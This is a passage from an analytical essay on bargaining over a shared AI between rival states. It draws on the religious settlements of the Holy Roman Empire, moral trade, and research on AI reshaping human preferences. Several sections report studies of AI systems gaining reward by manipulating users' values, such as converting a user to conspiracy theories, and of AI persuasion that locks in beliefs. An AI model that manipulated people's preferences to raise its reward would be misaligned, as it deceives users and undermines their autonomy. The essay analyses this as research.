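The peace was harder to apply where ruling a territory also gave power over the Empire. Under one clause, which the Protestants never accepted, a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory would lose it if he converted. In 1582 the archbishop of Cologne left the Catholic Church and tried to keep his lands. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and three of the other six were already Protestant, so his conversion would have given Protestants a majority. Catholic forces drove him out in a war that lasted until 1588. As in Fearon's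 model of the mountain pass, one concession could have shifted power suddenly.

The settlement also left many people out. It did not protect Calvinists, whose faith was spreading among the princes, or Anabaptists, whom both sides persecuted. Ordinary subjects had to conform or leave. In the Palatinate, the official church went from Lutheran to Calvinist, back to Lutheran and then to Calvinist again within about twenty-five years as rulers changed.

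The Empire nevertheless avoided a general religious war for 63 years. The peace weakened mainly in the institutions that the two faiths had to share. Catholics had a majority in the Diet, the assembly of the Empire's princes and cities, and many of them wanted Protestants to return church property taken since 1552. In 1608 a group of Protestant princes walked out of the Diet. Ten years later a revolt in Bohemia began the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's people.

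### Fixing the year and suspending the vote

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war in 1648, used a different method to divide the churches. Whoever had held a church property at the start of 1624 would keep it or get it back. Subjects could also keep the form of worship they had practised in that year, even if their ruler belonged to another faith.

The Protestants wanted 1618 as the reference year, before the war's Catholic victories, and the emperor's side wanted 1630, after most of them. The year 1624 is halfway between. Both sides could compromise on a date, though not on doctrine, because moving it a few years changed who held which churches without requiring anyone to say whose religion was true.

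The date also removed much of the danger in a ruler's conversion. When the elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, his subjects stayed Lutheran. Catholic and Protestant bishops even took turns ruling the prince-bishopric of Osnabrück from 1648 until the beginning of the nineteenth century, an arrangement Fearon thought unworkable for the Spanish throne. It was bearable in Osnabrück because neither side's bishops could change what their subjects believed.

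The treaty suspended majority voting on religious matters in the Diet. Catholic and Protestant members would separate into two bodies, and a measure could pass only if both agreed. This protected the Protestant minority, but it also let either side block any change it disliked. France and Sweden guaranteed the treaty, which gave the princes some protection against an emperor who tried to break it.

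Calvinists gained legal recognition in 1648, but Anabaptists and other small groups did not. The emperor also exempted most of his own hereditary lands from the 1624 rule, so it did not protect many Protestants in Austria and Bohemia. Elsewhere, rulers could still break the terms. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Lutherans and gave some only eight days to leave, though the treaty required at least three years. Pope Innocent X condemned the settlement, but the Catholic princes kept it.

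After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire had no further general war over religion before it ended in 1806, though France and the emperor still fought each other. The settlement followed decades of fighting that had convinced both sides they could not win. Princes who would once have refused to tolerate heresy may have accepted it only because they had already tried war. It would be terrible if AI powers had to fight a war to learn the same thing.

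Both settlements depended on separate territories. A Lutheran prince could run his churches, schools and courts without asking a Catholic neighbour to do anything differently. In the terms of the earlier example, most princes had come to accept a low s. Two versions of a shared AI could work similarly on assisted dying, censorship or religious education, as long as each government could confine its version to its own population.

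Common safety limits are more like the Diet, since they apply to everyone. Suspending the majority vote would protect a minority partner here too, but the partners would need to decide what happens when they disagree. The princes could fall back on the arrangements of 1624. An AI will meet new situations for which no such arrangement exists, and it may do harm by refusing to act as well as by acting. The partners would have to agree in advance on a default for those cases, which could be as hard as the original negotiation.

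Most of the Salzburg exiles found a home in Prussia, whose king wanted settlers. People who reject the rules of their country's AI could leave in the same sense only if they also had a different AI to use.

### Trading between moral views

Two people with different moral views can sometimes both gain without keeping apart. The philosopher Toby Ord called this moral trade in a 2015 paper of that name. In his example, Victoria thinks it is wrong to eat meat, and Paul thinks people should do more for the global poor. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives money to fight poverty. Suppose each loses 2 units by keeping their own promise and gains 5 from the other's. Each is then 3 units better off by their own standards, although neither has persuaded the other.

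Two governments could make a similar trade over rules that apply to everyone. If A cared intensely about animals and B about blasphemy, they could agree that their AI would never design factory farms or produce images of B's prophet in either country. Each would get the rule it wanted worldwide in exchange for accepting one it considered harmless. This is easier than a trade over assisted dying, where one government demands exactly what the other forbids.

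The experiments with settlers and Palestinians suggest that people with sacred values may accept moral trades when they would refuse money, because the other side gives up something of the same kind. A person who believes in strict moral prohibitions will still refuse a trade that requires taking part in something they consider wrong. Someone who thinks abortion is murder could promise to donate to charity as part of a trade, but not to perform an abortion.

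In Ord's example, Victoria must be able to trust that Paul has really stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped without the trade. Tests of a shared AI could help with the first, since both partners can see whether the system designs factory farms. The second is harder, because a government could pretend to care about a rule to win concessions for giving way. It could even adopt an objectionable policy just to bargain it away.

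### Deals that wait for a moral answer

Forethought considers deals that depend on the answer to a moral question. In its example, Ava is strongly motivated to do good if moral realism, the view that there are real facts about right and wrong, is true. Ben's motives do not depend on whether it is true. Ben promises to pay Ava if moral realism turns out to be roughly correct, and Ava promises to pay Ben if it does not.

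Suppose Ava and Ben both think moral realism is as likely to be correct as not. A unit of money is worth 1 to Ben either way, but to Ava it is worth 3 if moral realism is correct and 1 if it isn't. Ben promises to pay Ava 40 units if it is correct, and Ava promises to pay Ben 60 if it isn't. Ava expects to gain 0.5 × 3 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 30. Ben expects to gain 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Ava and Ben agree about the odds, unlike the principals in Critch's bets. Both expect to gain because Ava values money more if moral realism is correct, while Ben values it the same either way.

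Principals of a shared AI could make a similar deal about which theory of consciousness is right. Suppose A cares enormously about systems that can feel pain, and B cares only slightly. A could accept less influence in general in return for much more if the evidence showed that such systems existed. As with Critch's bets, they would have to agree to the deal before anyone knew the answer.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an answer to a moral question. Forethought accepts that people rarely settle such questions firmly enough to compel agreement, and suggests using an advanced AI as the arbiter. The parties would choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, test it for fairness and rigour, and agree on the wording of the question and the date for asking it. The model could rule for either party or cancel the deal. Forethought recognises that the parties would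 have to negotiate the choice of model and wording. A party that understood these systems better could probably predict a given model's answer, and would bargain for the model that favoured it.

Forethought also points out that such deals could benefit outsiders. If Ava gains influence in the case where moral realism is correct, everyone who shares her concerns benefits. Many people might therefore want to contribute a little to a joint deal, but larger groups are harder to organise, and any member can hold out for better terms.

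The princes of the Holy Roman Empire also left a question of truth open. Their treaties were formally meant to hold until Catholics and Protestants agreed on religion, but the treaties gave nobody the power to rule on who was right, and the two sides never agreed. This suited princes who would have rejected a ruling against them. A deal like Ava and Ben's needs parties who will honour it when the arbiter rules against them, and a government with a sacred value at stake could not easily promise that.

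## When the outcome changes what the parties want

A shared AI that advised governments, taught children and answered most people's questions would affect what its principals wanted. They might end up approving of the bargain mainly because they had lived under it. Nash's solution and Fearon's bargaining range both assume that what the parties want stays the same. A deal that waits years for a moral answer also assumes that the parties will still want the same things when the answer comes.

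### Why bargaining theory holds preferences fixed

Each gain in Nash's product depends on the party's own preferences. If those preferences change after the deal is signed, the same deal has two different surpluses and two different fair divisions, and the theory has no rule for choosing which to use.

*Why Comply?* (Checkel, 2001) cites political scientist Marc Lynch's observation that if interests can change during bargaining, it becomes "virtually impossible to model behavior". Assuming that interests stay fixed does little harm for most treaties. A tariff agreement, for example, changes what a country earns much more than what it values.

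Suppose country A cares about its traditional way of life and its income, and scores each from 0 to 100. Without a deal, it would score tradition at 60 and income at 40. Under a deal with country B, a shared AI would run much of A's economy and help teach its children, and A would score tradition at 20 and income at 90. When A signs, tradition counts for 80 percent of its satisfaction. After twenty years of the AI's lessons and advice, it counts for 30 percent.

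| A's values | No deal | Deal | A's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing (80 percent tradition) | 56 | 34 | −22 |
| Twenty years later (30 percent tradition) | 46 | 69 | +23 |

B gains 30, and its values stay the same. The deal is worse for A than no deal under its original values, so A should refuse it unless B offers compensation. But under A's later values, the Nash product is 23 × 30 = 690, and the bargain looks like a success.

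A's later approval can't settle the matter, because either choice produces people who endorse it. If A had refused and its people had kept their old values, they would have approved of refusing. The gain of 23 also doesn't outweigh the loss of 22, because the two figures measure satisfaction on different scales, as if they belonged to different people.

This could happen without the AI deceiving anyone. It might have taught A's children accurately about the drawbacks of the old way of life, and their new values might be wiser than their parents'. But the arithmetic would be the same if the AI had manipulated them.

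### The problem as AI researchers state it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem for AI in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Earlier work had warned that a machine rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

The usual model of a machine's choices is a Markov decision process, in which the machine takes an action a in state s, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is everything about a person that affects their judgement, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ as well as s, so someone has to decide which θ to use when evaluating each action.

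Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total after three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it does best by converting him. They also show that the same mathematics can describe a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. A government therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether an AI has educated its citizens or misled them.

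They compared eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| What the AI tries to achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction as people feel it at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as people judge it at the end | Earlier judgements count for nothing, so manipulation pays even more |
| Satisfaction by people's starting values | It can lock in those values |
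| Satisfaction by the values people would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help them to better values, and may still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without influencing values | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Influence can still pay, as clickbait does, and the AI is less capable |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of values | Someone must choose the correct set |
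| An improvement on having no AI, by every set of values people might come to hold | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows how people's values would develop with and without the AI. Real designers would have to estimate this, which makes their job even harder.

Later work has extended the problem to whole societies, the case that matters to governments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies changing values across a population, and quotes an argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment is about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Partners in a shared AI would probably disagree about which changes were legitimate. In the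 example, B has a strong incentive to call A's change in preferences legitimate.

### How far a chatbot can move opinion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

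The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points, while an older version of similar size moved it by about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points, so a developer's later adjustments to a model may matter more than its size. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling them with facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

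A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared the models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations, a longer wait than in the earlier study. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

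These were views about policy, and a person can change their mind about a tax without changing what they care about. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments closer to values. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient or a stricter view. When it argued for leniency, immorality ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned.

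This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation, but ratings of their control scenarios started near the middle and could hardly have shown such a drift. More troubling, people found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. If that is typical, asking citizens whether an AI has influenced them will reveal little.

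The decay in the larger study suggests that one conversation seldom changes anyone's lasting values. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a system that people consult every day for twenty years. After the experiment, the participants went back to their usual newspapers, friends and arguments, which probably helped to restore their old opinions. A shared AI might also summarize the newspapers and help with the arguments, so these might do less to restore people's old opinions.

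### When the AI learns from people it has taught

Developers train AI models partly on what people say they want, and the models then influence what people say. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can fix a population's beliefs in place. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own evidence and from an AI's report. The AI bases its report partly on what the people told it. Each person treats the report as independent confirmation, although it contains their own opinion, and then gives the AI a more confident opinion.

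With N − 1 people and one AI, the outcome depends on (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. If the product is greater than 1, the group grows ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both trust levels are just above 0.1. The AI would probably trust each person's report less as the group grew, so the result is less alarming for a large country than the formula alone suggests.

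Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small language model play people who consulted an AI authority about four topics from an online debating forum. On all four, the simulated people's views ended up close together near one extreme. The result shows how language models behave in such a loop, but the simulation left out real people's experiences and friends.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from a data set with 167,062 users and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed heavy users individually, the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They don't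 know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

If an AI's advice changes what citizens want, a shared AI that learned its principals' wishes from their citizens would partly be learning its own earlier advice. A review clause would not solve this, because the AI would already have influenced the people voting at the review. Values could then become locked in, so that they could not be changed in practice even though the treaty permits it.

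### Institutions have always done this

Defenders of the international model can reply that schools, churches and parliaments also shape what people want, and that people still manage to judge them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research finding that people tend to like something more after choosing it, so a government might come to value a treaty more after signing it, even if no AI influenced it.

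International bodies may also change the officials who work in them. In *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, Checkel (2005) distinguishes three ways this can happen. Members may conform to a norm because doing so benefits them, because it is what people in their role do, or because others persuade them that the norm is right. In an earlier study, Checkel compared how Germany and Ukraine responded to new European norms on citizenship and minority rights. Calculations of interest explained more in Germany, while persuasion explained more in Ukraine, where institutions were new and many officials were novices.

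The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, should be an easy place to find such changes, since its officials have a duty to put the Union's interest above their own countries'. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, Hooghe (2005) surveyed 105 of its top officials in 1996 and 93 in 2002. They favoured European decision-making more than national elites or the public did, but their time in the Commission explained little of this. Each year of service went with a rise of only 0.014 points on a seven-point scale of support for supranational government, so an official would need 71 years to move one point, and even this effect was not statistically significant. Whether the official came from a federal country such as Germany or Belgium mattered far more.

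But among the 78 officials who had joined before they were thirty, support rose by 0.077 points for each year of service, or one point in about thirteen years. Hooghe compared officials with different lengths of service rather than following the same people through their careers, so some of the difference may reflect who stayed. Still, the result fits her wider argument that early experience has the most influence, and that national schools, families and parties reach people long before any international body does.

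This evidence is less reassuring when applied to a shared AI. The Commission had little effect on most of its officials because they joined as adults with settled views and kept their ties to national governments and parties. An AI tutor would start teaching children at six. It would have the role that national schools have in Hooghe's account, and both partners' children might have the same tutor.

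An AI can also adjust its influence far more precisely than an institution can. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Advertisers and political campaigns also test their messages, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large if a single system chooses its replies this way with everyone. It is larger still if the system's developers reward it for the approval that the partners later use to judge the bargain.

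Some of this influence might be welcome. If a shared AI brought two hostile peoples' values closer, their governments would have less to fight about. Checkel (2004) uses the term "deep cooperation" for cooperation that changes preferences or identities, and many Europeans would count such changes among the European Union's achievements. The partners might still object if only one side's values changed.

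### Whose values should judge the deal

The simplest answer is to judge the deal by the values the parties hold when they sign. This protects a party from a bargain that satisfies it only by changing what it wants, but it can also bind later generations to the signers' mistaken values. The US Constitution, for example, barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause before then. An AI could enforce a similar clause indefinitely.

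Serving people's starting values doesn't always preserve them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, which he will then hate, and it will keep him there if it still follows his original wishes.

A more cautious rule accepts only deals that beat having no deal by both the old values and the new, like the last objective in the table of eight. A's original deal fails this test, but suppose B agrees to a gentler version that leaves A with 55 for tradition and 65 for income. This version is worth 57 by A's first values, against 56 without a deal, and 62 by its later values, against 46. A gives up some of what its later self would have enjoyed, but neither generation can say that the deal made things worse. The rule is attractive where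 such versions exist, but there may be none on assisted dying or another question with two opposed answers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in 2004 that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. This avoids relying on present prejudices or on the values that the AI happens to produce. Carroll and colleagues group the proposal with objectives that treat one set of values as correct, and object that choosing that set is itself a moral judgement.

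Negotiators would have to rely heavily on an estimate nobody could check. In the example, A's original deal is better for A than no deal if tradition counts for less than about 56 percent of A's satisfaction. A should sign if the AI estimated that A's people would settle on 50 percent after reflection, and refuse if it estimated 60 percent. But A's government would be foolish to accept an estimate of 50 percent from a system that its rival had helped to train. Two peoples might also reflect carefully and still disagree, as Catholics and Protestants did.

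Partners could instead leave the final values open and agree on a procedure for revising them, with limits on how the AI may influence people in the meantime. They could forbid it to argue for either side in their disputes, and leave children's moral education to each country's own teachers. They could also limit the length and speed of its replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write replies of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending them, it was no more persuasive than the debaters they had coached. These limits would be a hindrance in a medical emergency, so the partners might apply them only to political and moral questions.

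They would also need to know whether the limits were working. A could keep the AI out of a randomly chosen tenth of its schools and, after some years, compare those pupils' values with other pupils' values. Pupils talk to each other across schools, so the comparison would probably understate the AI's influence. But it would give the partners evidence of that influence, which a vote among the AI's users could not. They would still have to decide whether any change in values was legitimate.

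This approach seems the most practical of the four, because rivals can agree on it without agreeing about what is good. But it isn't neutral, because a rule against arguing about disputed matters favours whatever people already believe. A government that thinks its citizens' present values are corrupt will see limits on persuasion as protecting the corruption.

The timing of the talks also matters. MacAskill and Ord have suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what it ultimately values. A more modest proposal is a "short reflection" before any state deploys a very advanced AI, perhaps when a rival expects to be within two years of having one. States would agree not to deploy it until they could show it was under control, and would negotiate which uses and goals were acceptable. They would probably agree easily on medical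 research and clean energy. It would be harder to agree on promoting one state's ideology, and perhaps also on fundamental physics, because it could lead to new weapons.

Two years is far too short to settle moral questions, and the state in the lead would still have to convince the others that it would keep its word. A short reflection could at most produce a list of permitted uses and some limits on influence, leaving the harder questions for later. But people would choose those limits before the system whose objectives they were negotiating had a chance to persuade them. Existing AI would already have influenced their values, though, since an estimated 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Teng and colleagues.
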